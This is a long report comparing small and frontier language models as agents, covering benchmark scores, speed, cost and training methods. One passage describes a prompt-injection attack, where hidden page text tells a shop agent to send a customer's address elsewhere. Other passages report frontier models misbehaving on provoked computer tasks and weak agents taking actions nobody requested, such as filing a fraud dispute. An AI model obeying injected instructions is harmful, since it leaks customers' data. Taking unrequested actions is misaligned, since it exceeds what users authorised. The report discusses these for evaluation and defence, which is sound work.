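| A, one call | Qwen3 1.7B | Granite 4 3B | Ministral 3 3B |
| B, two linked calls | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 2B | none |
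| C, D and E | none | none | none |

Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3 14B came close to the 80% target in tier B. Their success rate was 84%, but the lower end of the interval was 78%. From tier C upwards, no open model met even the 60% target.

Beyond the first two tiers, size is a poor guide to performance. In tier D, the newer Qwen3.5 2B passed 32% of runs, compared with 9% for Qwen3 32B. Ministral 3 14B did worse than the 8B version in every tier. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24B parameters, passed 93% of single calls but only 16% of two-call chains. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect a mismatch in how it formats tool calls. A developer who tried only that model might wrongly conclude that 24B parameters are too few for two linked calls.

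The small models were much cheaper and faster per passed task. The open models' costs assume a Mac that is always in use at $0.50 an hour.

| Model | Runs passed | Cost per passed task | Time per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 3B | 40.0% | $0.00046 | 3.3 s |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55.2% | $0.00098 | 7.1 s |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.9% | $0.0022 | 16.0 s |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | $0.033 | 40.8 s |

GPT-5 cost 15 times as much as Gemma running on the Mac and three times as much as Gemma running on a rented data-centre processor. Those ratios are based on GPT-5's old prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, the same tokens would cost between $0.0016 and $0.0026 per passed task, about as much as Gemma on the Mac. AgentFloor didn't include Luna, so Luna's success rate on its tasks is unknown.

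These averages also come mostly from the easy tiers. Gemma never completed a tier E task, so no number of retries would have produced a success there.

### How the models failed, and what helped

GPT-5 and Gemma 4 26B both failed most of tier E, but in different ways. GPT-5 stopped early in 39% of its runs, after at least two successful tool calls. In another 24%, it wrote a plan but made at most one tool call. It completed only part of the task in 18% and ran out of steps in 8%. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of its runs, called tools that don't exist in 36%, and stopped early in 23%.

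As a result, a remedy that works for one model can be useless for another. Karmakar and Chatterjee tried several:

- They told the models that they must call the tool for submitting a decision. On one tier E task, which involves putting together a bundle of purchases, this raised Ministral 3 8B from zero successes in five runs to five in five. The model had already been doing the work correctly and then writing its answer as ordinary text. The instruction did nothing for Gemma, GPT-5 or two other models, which failed before they had anything to submit.
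- They doubled GPT-5's step limit. Its successes on the same purchasing task rose from one in nine to four in nine, but it never used the extra steps on the other tasks in tiers D and E.
- They asked the models to plan first, then act, then submit. All four models they tried got worse, by 5 to 33 points. Ministral 3 8B, which lost the most, obeyed the instruction not to call tools while planning, and then wrote an answer without calling any.

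The last result is a reason not to add structure to a prompt just because it seems sensible. Reading a few dozen failed runs takes little effort and can show whether a model lacks the ability or merely skipped the final call.

### Newer models on short business tasks

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its 10% in tier E is weak evidence about today's frontier models. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, December 2026) tested sixteen models, including more recent frontier models, on 555 customer-management tasks such as refunds, bookings and payments. The researchers work for Salesforce, which sells software for this kind of work. A model passes a task only if it passes every check, including checks on the required actions, their order, the reply to the customer and the final state of the records.

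| Model | All tasks | Hard tasks | Cost of all 555 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | 79.7% | $16.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.7% | 78.4% | $191.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 74.3% | $106.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.7% | 73.6% | $4.77 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.7% | 75.7% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.0% | 66.2% | $40.62 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 64.3% | 50.0% | – |

GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget hosted model, came within two points of Claude Opus 5 at a fortieth of the cost. Muse Glimmer 30B, a small open model, was four points behind Opus and scored highest of all sixteen models in customer support, the hardest of the nine business areas. It was also the slowest, averaging 85 seconds of model time per task. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, nominally the same size, took under six seconds but failed half the hard tasks.

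The gaps are small partly because the tasks are short. They require only 1.6 actions on average, so the results are better evidence about the lower half of AgentFloor's range than about long plans. At every turn, the surrounding software also has the model pick one area of work, such as transfers, and then gives it only that area's instructions and tools. Not having to choose among all the tools at once probably helps a small model, although the researchers didn't run the test without this arrangement.

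Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to fail the same tasks from run to run. It passed 85.5% of tasks on average over three rounds. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed about 63% of the tasks all three times, but it passed 78%. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than one would expect from the average pass rate, as with misread emails.

Many failures were also invisible in the reply. Across the sixteen models, 650 runs had an acceptable reply but failed another check, about a tenth of all runs with a graded reply. In most of these, the model had skipped a required operation or hadn't repeated it often enough. In one case, the agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase, and only the doubled loyalty points revealed the mistake. In the shop, software should therefore check the order database before anyone tells the customer that a new kettle is on its way.

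### Customer service under written rules

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, created τ-bench, a family of tests that use longer conversations. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task has a simulated customer with a goal, such as getting an earlier flight, and a database of accounts and orders. The agent has tools for reading and changing the records, and must follow explicit rules, such as those on refunds and fees.

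Manohararajah and Thangarasa used the latest version, τ³-bench, to test a 4B model that Exstill had trained for this role and eight other open models of up to 4.5B parameters. Each model attempted each of 20 tasks per domain four times. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for Exstill's model and the five best of the others.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Banking | Mean |
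|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exstill's 4B agent | 72.5 | 86.2 | 97.5 | 11.2 | 66.9 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 62.5 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 18.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 65.0 | 67.5 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 25.0 | 57.5 | 76.2 | 5.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.2 | 30.0 | 85.0 | 12.5 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 58.8 | 73.8 | 6.2 | 16.2 | 38.8 |

Exstill's agent averaged 85% on the first three domains, and Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that frontier models routinely exceed 80% on them. The comparison is rough, because Exstill used only 20 tasks per domain and Sierra has since revised many of the older tasks. Exstill also tested its own model, but LFM2.5-2.6B, made by another company, isn't far behind.

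A strong result in one domain is a poor predictor of results in another. Gemma 4 E4B succeeded in 74% of its retail attempts but only 6% of its telecom attempts, while Qwen3.5-4B did badly in retail and well in telecom. A model's results can change substantially even between versions of the same test. On the previous version, Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.5% in retail, the highest of any model tested.

The number of steps doesn't explain why banking is so hard. Manohararajah and Thangarasa followed eight successful cases turn by turn. The two longest took 18 turns each and were in telecom, the agent's best domain, while the two banking cases took 10 and 11. Banking differs in that the agent has to find the rules in a collection of 698 documents instead of receiving them in advance. According to Sierra, the average task draws on about 19 of those documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. *Learning on the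 Job* (2026), which uses the same tasks, argues that most companies are in this position because their internal rules were never in a model's training data.

Frontier models also struggle with banking, though less. When Sierra published the domain in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 25.5% of attempts. It succeeded in only about 40% even when given the relevant documents, so finding the rules is just part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% while doing its own searching, twice the best small model's score. It solved 20.6% of tasks in all four attempts, whereas the figure would be 2% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Evidently it can do some tasks reliably and can't do others, so a business could safely automate the reliable ones if it could identify them.

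Sierra reports three behaviors that set the strongest agents apart. They search again whenever the customer brings up something new, while the weakest search only once, at the start. Their search queries are also more precise, and GPT-5.5 needed 9 searches per task where GPT-5.2 needed 19. Finally, they stop when the job is done. Weaker models often took the right actions and then added one nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a request for a new card. The same tendency made Gemma4 E2B operate the wrong device in the home-automation study.

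Success also takes time. Even at a smaller 1.7B model's average speed on the B300, about 2.5 seconds per turn, each of the eight cases would take between 10 and 57 seconds.

### Tools help more than teams

Developers often respond to a model's limits by giving it tools or dividing the work among several copies of it. *Rethinking Scale* (Wang and Brorsson, 2026) compared these options for 27 open models, nearly all under 10B parameters, on 20 sets of financial questions. It tested each model alone, as an agent with a calculator and two search tools, and as a team. The team had a supervisor that passed each question to one of three specialists and wasn't allowed to answer any itself.

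| | Model alone | One agent with tools | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a usable answer | 99.7% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Average time per question | 12.4 s | 23.3 s | 22.8 s |
| Tokens per question | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |
| Average relative gain in quality | – | 4.85 | 0.36 |

Tools improved the answers but made the system less dependable. The single agent gave no usable answer to one question in five, often because its growing history no longer fitted into the model's context. The team of agents failed even more often, typically because the supervisor never handed the question over or the handover went wrong. The team also used almost twice as many tokens as the single agent and improved the answers much less.

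The gain of 4.85 is less impressive than it looks because it is an average of relative improvements. A rise from 2% to 20% counts as 9, so a few models with very poor starting scores can dominate the average. The benefit also depended on the task. Agents with tools tended to do best at answering questions, summarising and judging credit risk, and teams did best at predicting bankruptcies, usually by a small margin. The plain model was often the best choice for labelling sentiment or picking out names in a text, which fits the earlier finding that classification needs little more than one short call.

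Many of the models are now old, and the five-turn limit may have stopped some agents before they finished. Still, a small model that can't reliably pass a result from one call to the next is a poor choice for a team of agents, because every handover also requires passing on a result.

Wang and Brorsson advise developers to fall back on the plain model when an agent gets stuck, so that the user still gets an answer. That works for a question about a company's accounts. But if an agent stalls halfway through replacing a customer's kettle, the software has to find out which changes the agent has already made before trying again, or it may ship a second replacement.

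## Can small models operate a screen at human speed?

Small models can't yet match people's speed on short tasks. A small model can choose a click in a fifth of a second, but complete systems usually need three seconds or more per step and often take more steps than a person would. On long office jobs, frontier agents now take less time than people, although they usually leave part of the job undone.

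### The loop and its clock

A computer-use agent operates programs through the same screens that people use. It repeats a loop until the task is finished:

1. The software around the model takes a screenshot or extracts the page's text.
2. The model reads this together with the task and a record of what it has done so far.
3. The model writes an action, such as a click at a certain point, often after a sentence or two of reasoning.
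4. The software moves the mouse or types.
5. The program responds, and the software waits for the new screen.

One pass through the loop is a step, so

task time = steps × (capture + reading + writing + acting + waiting)

*PastForward* (2026) proposes a way to speed up agents that run on phones and other small devices. It measured these parts on a Galaxy S26 Ultra over 17 tasks in four apps. The row above the total covers everything from the action to the next screen.

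| Part of the step | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the prompt and screen | 2.62 s | 52 s |
| Model writes the action | 5.95 s | 119 s |
| Phone acts and shows the next screen | 2.52 s | 50 s |
| Total | 11.09 s | 222 s |

A model twice as fast would cut the 20 steps from 222 seconds to 136. Even if the model took no time, the steps would still take 50 seconds. People have to wait for the app too, but they can look for the next button while the page is still loading.

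On a graphics processor, small models are already near that limit. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) describes a model for phone screens that picks an action without writing text and takes 96 milliseconds per step in a synthetic test. An ordinary fine-tuned model takes 207 milliseconds, about half of it spent writing roughly eleven tokens. With the phone's 2.52-second wait added to each step, 20 steps would take 52 seconds with the first model and 55 with the second.

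### Waiting for the right moment to look

Some of the waiting is deliberate. *cua-speedrun* (2026) profiled two test environments for agents, and both pause for a fixed two seconds after every action, which adds 40 seconds over 20 steps. In one of them, OSWorld, which has 369 desktop tasks, sending the action and fetching the screenshot took only another 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. The paper's own faster setup carries out a click in about 27 milliseconds, including 25 milliseconds between pressing the button and releasing it.

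Without a pause, the agent may capture a half-loaded page and choose its next action from that. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) proposes a separate component that watches the screen continuously and decides when the agent should look. The component can't simply wait for the picture to stop changing, because a clock or a blinking cursor never stops and a page may pause halfway through loading. The paper counts the time an agent wastes in a step as

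wasted time = idle time + penalty if the agent looked too early or its action was stale

An action is stale if it was right for the screen in the model's screenshot but is wrong by the time the software carries it out. The risk is higher with slow models. On the phone above, more than eight seconds pass between the screenshot and the tap, which is long enough for a notification to cover the button.

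*The World Won't Wait* (2026) timed models in live games that keep running while a model decides, including Snake, which advances every 0.67 seconds. Decision models, which choose from fixed answers, typically responded faster than that, except for one with 27B parameters that took 0.86 seconds. GPT-6.1 Sol typically took between 5 and 31 seconds, depending on the game, so the snake would move at least seven times before each decision. Occasional long delays are also a problem. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a hosted model, was usually quick, but its slowest 5% of responses in Mario took at least 13.6 seconds.

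### Where the minutes go

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, made the first detailed study of how computer-use agents spend their time. They ran Agent S2, then the leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps. GPT-4.1 planned each step and checked afterwards whether it had worked. A 7B model, UI-TARS, turned each plan into a point on the screen.

Planning and checking took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the application. The small model took 3% to 6%, because it processed a single screenshot and always generated 12 tokens. Screenshots and actions together took at most about 5%. The agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues expect a typical user to do in under 30 seconds.

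Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because each prompt contained all the previous screenshots, plans and checks. If the time per step rises evenly from one second to three over 50 steps, the run takes 100 seconds, but the first 25 steps take about 38. An agent that needed half as many steps would therefore save well over half the time.

To find out how many steps were unnecessary, two computer science students worked out a short route through each of the 369 tasks, using the shortcuts an ordinary user would know. Abhyankar and colleagues then compared these routes with the recorded runs of 16 agents. A failed task earned nothing, and a successful one earned

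credit = steps a person needs ÷ steps the agent took

Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 solved 41.4% of the tasks, but its score fell to 28.2% after deductions for extra steps, which implies that it took about 1.5 times as many steps as necessary. A stricter count treats several actions as one step if a person could do them without looking at the screen again, such as clicking on a field, typing and pressing Enter. By that count it scored 17.4%, which implies 2.4 times as many steps as necessary. The paper reports a range of 1.4 to 2.7 times for the leading agents.

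### Newer comparisons with people

Agents have become much better since then, but they are still slow at short tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests how well agents handle individual interface components. The fastest combination of model and input tested, GPT-5.4 mini with screenshots in which software had marked every clickable element, took 3.7 times as long as a person. The slowest, GPT-5 mini with plain screenshots, took 21.5 times as long, averaging 72 seconds per successful task. Both are cheaper hosted models of undisclosed size.

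Accurate agents can still be inefficient. Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of these tasks, but only 56.1% within the number of steps a person needed. Even the 56.1% figure overstates its efficiency, because the tool it used can combine up to four actions into one step.

On long tasks, however, some models may be faster than people. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of long professional tasks. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), it has 108 tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours and agents about 318 tool calls. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Both times are shorter than the human median, but they come from simulations and cover only the tasks that work without internet access.

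The time saved depends on what the agent leaves unfinished. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score. According to Epoch AI, each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the partial score is the average share an agent passes. The stricter score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The best agent in July had a partial score of 54.8% but finished only 20.6% of the tasks. A person who has to find and repair the missing part of a two-hour job may not save much time.

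### Seconds per step

Most figures for current systems come from the companies that sell them. In January, Yutori (2026), which makes models for operating browsers and desktops, compared its Navigator n1 with models from two larger companies. H Company's *Holo3.1* (2026) reports a time for its 35B model on a DGX Spark, the small machine used in the home-automation study. Zunic's *Speed Matters* gives a time for Browser Use's agent, BU 1.0.

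| System | Time per step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.8 s | 156 s |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6.2 s | 124 s |
| Navigator n1 | 3.6 s | 72 s |
| Holo3.1 35B-A3B on DGX Spark | 3.3 s | 66 s |
| BU 1.0 | 3 s | 60 s |

The companies may not all include the wait for the screen, so differences of half a second mean little. H Company's result is notable because the model runs on a machine that can sit on a desk. The company's older setup, which stored the model at 8 bits per parameter, took 6.8 seconds per step. Storing it at 4 bits and changing the surrounding software halved that time. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions have the same OSWorld score, about two points below the 16-bit original. At 3.3 seconds per step, the thirty actions in the shop's old warehouse program would take about 100 seconds.

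Zunic, a co-founder of Browser Use, also claims that the company's BU 1.0 finishes a web task in 68 seconds on average, compared with 225 for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and 330 for OpenAI's model. The company adapted the automatic judge to suit the way its own agent reads pages, and the rival models are from 2025. Zunic writes that the agents are becoming as fast as human workers, but gives no timings of people.

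### How much small models get done

Microsoft's Fara1.5 models are small open models that operate a browser. *Fara1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues) tests them on two benchmarks that use live websites. One of them, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, according to automatic judges.

| Model | Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
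| Fara1.5-4B | 57.3 | 80.8 |
| Fara1.5-9B | 63.4 | 86.6 |
| Fara1.5-27B | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| OpenAI Operator | 58.3 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with Microsoft's tools | 83.4 | 93.4 |

The Fara1.5 scores are averages over three runs, in which a commercial service kept the browser sessions stable. The 9B model scores higher than Operator, an early OpenAI agent, on the harder benchmark, but 20 points lower than GPT-5.4. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* reports a score of more than 90% for the 27B model on Online-Mind2Web, but the table gives a lower figure. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes with a description of the test.

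The choice of judge can change a score by more than ten points. Microsoft Research's *Fara-7B* reports that an earlier Microsoft model scored 73.5% on WebVoyager with an automatic judge and 62% with human judges. On Online-Mind2Web, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored higher with human judges, at 69.0%, than in Yutori's list of automatic results, at 57.3%. Yutori reports 97.3% for its Navigator n1.5, confirmed by outside human judges. That score suggests popular websites are no longer a hard test for the best agents, but it can't be compared directly with Fara1.5's.

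Desktop results are closer. Yutori hosts its model and sells access by the token, but *Navigator n2* (2026) gives the model's size as 27B parameters. OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of OSWorld. The last column shows the partial score on the long tasks.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator n2, 27B | 85.3 | 65.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 62.6 |

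Yutori compiled this table. Newer frontier models do better on the long tasks; OpenAI lists Astra at 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% on the offline tasks. Even so, a 27B model costing $1.46 per task comes close to them. People who tried the original OSWorld tasks, which are short, completed 72.4% of them, and several agents now complete more.

H Company's models are open. Its Holo3 35B A3B, which uses about 3B of its 35B parameters for each token, scored 77.8% on OSWorld-Verified. Holo3.1 added versions with 0.8B, 4B and 9B parameters and did better on phones. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the 35B model scored 79.3% and the 4B and 9B models scored 71%. H Company announced Holo4 in September and now recommends the 35B and 27B versions of Holo4, but the smaller sizes exist only as Holo3.1.

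### Learning from recorded tasks

Small models learn to operate a screen mostly by imitating recordings of finished tasks. Each recording contains screenshots, reasoning and actions. Companies have larger models generate the recordings because it would be too expensive to have people annotate dozens of steps per task.

For Fara1.5, the larger model was GPT-5.4, and another model played the user and answered GPT-5.4's questions. Automatic checks then discarded any recording in which the agent failed, took needless steps, or went ahead when it should have asked. Awadallah and colleagues also stopped GPT-5.4 from using some shortcuts, such as typing a complicated web address to skip several pages, because a small model couldn't learn them. The final training data had about two million samples, 60% of them from live websites.

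Fara1.5 is trained to reproduce the next thought and action from the three latest screenshots and the text of everything earlier. A click action contains the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the screen. The model learns to predict these coordinates directly from the image, so it doesn't need a second model to locate the button or access to the program's internal structure. It could therefore operate the shop's warehouse program, which can be used only through its screens.

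Recordings from public websites can't cover tasks like sending emails or booking flights, because a training run mustn't do these for real. Microsoft had a coding agent build working copies of six kinds of site, including an email client and a marketplace. On new tasks in these copies, Fara1.5-9B succeeded 71.8% of the time, close to GPT-5.4's 79.4%. The older Fara-7B, which had trained only on public sites, succeeded 18.8% of the time.

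Training on copies of websites also improves a model's performance on the real ones. Awadallah and colleagues built copies of four public websites and trained a 9B model on them, and its success rate on the live sites rose from 73.4% to 83.4%. A company with an unusual internal program could probably do the same, but someone would have to build the copy. Microsoft's first copies often had buttons that did nothing, and people had to test and correct them.

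Yutori adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. The program checks the result, for example by looking for a new calendar entry, instead of relying on the model's report. Other agents try each task beforehand to find cases where the program would reward a wrong result.

### Saving time around the model

Changing the software around a model can save as much time as switching to a faster model. The simplest change is to shorten what the model writes. On Browser Use's servers, one output token takes about as long as 215 input tokens, so the company abbreviated the model's commands until most fit into 10 to 15 tokens. At the company's measured speed of 6.3 milliseconds per token, a 100-token explanation before each click would add about 0.6 seconds.

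A shorter history prevents later steps from slowing down. Fara1.5 keeps only three screenshots, and MagenticLite, Microsoft's application for running small models as agents, summarizes earlier exchanges. Browser Use keeps the full history but puts it before the current page so that the prompt cache can reuse it. Shortening the history partly conflicts with caching it, because the cache can't reuse text that has changed.

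Page text can replace many screenshots. Zunic reports that each image adds about 0.8 seconds, or 16 seconds over 20 steps. BU 1.0 therefore normally works from the browser's description of the page and requests an image only when necessary. For long pages, a separate call returns only the fact required, such as a price.

Text isn't always faster on a desktop. Programs can supply a similar description, called an accessibility tree, but Abhyankar and colleagues found that generating one took 3 to 26 seconds. Adding the tree also made prompts much longer. It cut one image-editing task from 49 steps to 17 but increased a spreadsheet task from 14 steps to the limit of 50. These results cover only one task per application, so they show that the effect varies but not which programs benefit.

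Grouping several actions into one call reduces the number of calls a task needs. In the human routes for OSWorld, an average spreadsheet task takes 13.6 single actions but only 5.9 groups, because the sheet stays in view throughout. Chrome tasks fall only from 6.8 to 5.0, because clicks in a browser often open something new. At 3.3 seconds per call, grouping would cut the spreadsheet task from 45 seconds to 19. However, a pop-up could appear after the first action and receive the remaining ones.

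An agent can also avoid the screen. In Yutori's example, renaming 100 photos takes either one short command or 100 rounds of clicking and typing. MagenticLite has a 14B model that plans, writes code and calls Fara1.5 only for work in the browser. Where clicking is unavoidable, a developer can save the expensive model for difficult steps. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) criticises the usual practice of calling a frontier model for every step, which can cost more than a dollar per task.

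### Failures, and when to hand back

The gap between small and large models is clear on less common websites. On WebTailBench, which tests tasks that other benchmarks neglect, Fara1.5-9B reached the right final result 32.3% of the time, compared with 57.4% for GPT-5.4. Fara1.5-9B scored twice as high, 64.5%, for taking the right steps along the way. An agent like this often fills in most of a form and then submits the wrong thing or doesn't submit anything.

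Pop-ups and layout changes are a particular risk for models that click by position. A coordinate that pointed to "Cancel" may point to "Confirm" after a banner pushes the page down. Software can catch some of these cases by taking a new screenshot just before the click and comparing the area around the target with the earlier one. This adds a fraction of a second, which is a worthwhile delay when the click would ship goods or move money.

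Web pages can also contain hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Suppose the shop's agent opens a supplier's page that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the customer's address to another site. The model receives its task and the page as one stream of tokens, and it may follow the wrong part. Microsoft describes its protection against these attacks as unfinished and advises users to run Fara-7B in an isolated environment, away from sensitive data. Instruction-following and safety examples together make up only 0.1% of Fara1.5's training mix. Limits outside the model, such as a login that can't issue refunds and a list of the sites the agent may open, are more dependable.

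Frontier models also cause unintended harm. OpenAI tested models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of them, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%. An automatic review of Sol's actions cut its rate to 4.3%. The test included no small open models, but a similar independent check should help them at least as much.

Microsoft trained Fara1.5 to stop and ask the user at what it calls critical points:

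- The task needs personal information that the user hasn't given.
- The request is ambiguous, or lacks a detail the agent needs now.
- The next action can't be undone and the user hasn't approved it.

In the shop, the agent could find the order and fill in the replacement form, then stop before clicking the button that creates the shipment. A clerk would see the customer's message and the completed form side by side. If the clerk takes ten seconds to approve it, a 100-second task would take 110 seconds, plus any time spent waiting for the clerk.

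An agent that asks for approval too often cancels the benefit of automation, because someone has to stay nearby to answer. Microsoft Research adjusted Fara1.5 after finding that its predecessor's stops could interrupt harmless work such as filling in forms. A shop could also approve a class of actions in advance, such as replacements worth under $30 for orders that have not already had one, and let ordinary code check both conditions. The agent would then hand back only the exceptions and any run where the screen stays the same after two or three attempts.

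## Where do small models' reasoning and knowledge fall short?

Cheap models come closest to frontier models on routine office work where other software supplies the facts. They fall furthest behind when they have to recall facts themselves or carry out scientific research. On a broad index of hard tests, cheap hosted models score roughly half as high as the leading models, and the best small open models score about a third as high.

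### The overall gap

Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index from nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. In October 2026 the company added two tests and revised three, so earlier scores are on a different scale. Inkling-Small scored 40 on the older scale, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size*. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small's successor scores 31 on the current scale, a gain of 18 points, which implies a score of 13 for Inkling-Small.

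The table uses only current scores, with the models at high or maximum effort.

| Model | Kind | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | frontier | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | frontier | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | frontier | 59 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta's strongest | 44 |
| Muse Ember | budget hosted | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | budget hosted | 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | budget hosted | 28 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | small open | 20 |
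| Qwen3.8-27B | small open | 20 |

Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Meta's Muse Ember is 26 points behind Astra but only eight behind Meta's Muse Wonder, so comparing it only with Wonder hides most of the gap. However, Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini writes about 152,000 tokens per index task, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would label an email.

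The gap also varies widely from test to test. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the leader on each test in late October, and the table compares the leaders' scores with those of the two best budget models.

| Test | Task | Highest score | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 78% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 68.1% | – |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 33% (Muse Wonder Full) | 22.8% | 20.8% |
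| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complex command-line jobs | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 40.9% | 32.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 27.2% | 34.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) | – | 20% |

Muse Ember matches both Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA, a test of 657 private tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Models use tools to look up the records they need, so the test requires very little memorized knowledge.

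The score is the average share of each task's objectives that the model completes, with zero for any task in which it breaks something it should have left alone, so Ember's 68.1% doesn't mean that it finished two thirds of the tasks. Meta reports 37.8% for Ember on a test of the same name and doesn't explain the difference, though a stricter rule for partly finished tasks might account for it. In Meta's table, Ember also scores well above Haiku and GPT-6 Luna.

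### Recalling facts

AA-Omniscience tests factual recall with 3,000 questions on subjects such as business, law, medicine and science. Artificial Analysis found that Muse Ember answered 21.1% correctly, compared with 34.7% for Haiku 5.5 and 50.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same effort setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 31 on the overall index, five points below Ember. A buyer who needs a knowledgeable model could easily pick the wrong one by relying on the index.

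Part of Ember's low score comes from caution, because it declines 64% of the questions. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of false answers among all the questions that a model doesn't get right. Ember's is 17.4%, half of Haiku's. The share of all questions that a model answers falsely is then

false answers = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

The table applies this formula to four models. The last column leaves out the questions that a model declined.

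| Model | Correct | False | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | 21% | 14% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35% | 23% | 60% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 34% | 18% | 66% |
| Inkling-Small | 32% | 41% | 44% |

Ember and Haiku are about equally accurate on the questions they answer, but Haiku answers more often. Ember may well be able to answer some of the questions it declines. It would have to get 21% of them right to match Haiku's overall accuracy, which is conceivable, and 46% to match Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is hard to believe when it gets only 61% right on the questions it does answer.

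Inkling-Small and its successor know about the same amount by this measure, but the older model is far more dangerous in a customer chat. If someone asks whether a kettle is safe to use on another country's voltage, "I don't know" leads to a lookup or a call to a colleague, while a false answer goes straight to the customer.

### Why small models know less

The total number of parameters seems to limit how many facts a model can store. *Physics of Language Models, Part 3.3* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, about two bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people, which let them calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained and how much of it each model had learned. Models of different sizes all levelled off near two bits per parameter if they saw each fact about 1,000 times in training, and near one bit if they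 saw it about 100 times.

By that estimate, LFM2.5-2.6B, which has 2.69 billion parameters, could hold at most about 5.4 billion bits (0.7 gigabytes) of facts, and Inkling 2 Mini about ten times as much. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) later reported a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random strings, which contain no patterns that a model could learn instead of memorizing. The two figures measure different things, but in both experiments capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

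Thinking Machines has newer evidence from a research model that can vary how many times it runs its middle layers for each token. Each extra pass adds computation but no parameters. More passes didn't improve the model's results on AA-Omniscience or three other knowledge tests. Inkling 2 Mini, which makes three passes, does about as well on AA-Omniscience as other models of its total size.

Two larger models fit the same pattern. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling-Small surpassed the much larger Inkling on reasoning and agentic coding, but Inkling remained better on knowledge and factual accuracy.

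More parameters don't guarantee a much better score, though. Inkling 2 Small has more than twice as many parameters as Inkling-Small, but its accuracy on AA-Omniscience is only 34%, compared with 32% for Inkling-Small. One reason is that it attempted 53% of the questions, while Inkling-Small attempted 77%. Another may be that the facts a model still lacks are rare ones that appear too seldom in its training data for it to learn. For the same reasons, Muse Ember's low score doesn't prove that it has fewer parameters than Haiku.

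### Why their reasoning gives out sooner

A model can perform only a limited number of sequential calculations before it has to produce a token. A small model usually has fewer or narrower layers, so it can do less within that limit. The same research model shows the effect of computation alone, because extra passes add computation without changing its parameters. Thinking Machines found that the length of task it could handle without writing down any reasoning, measured in human working time, rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a sequential reasoning test, the model kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it was trained with.

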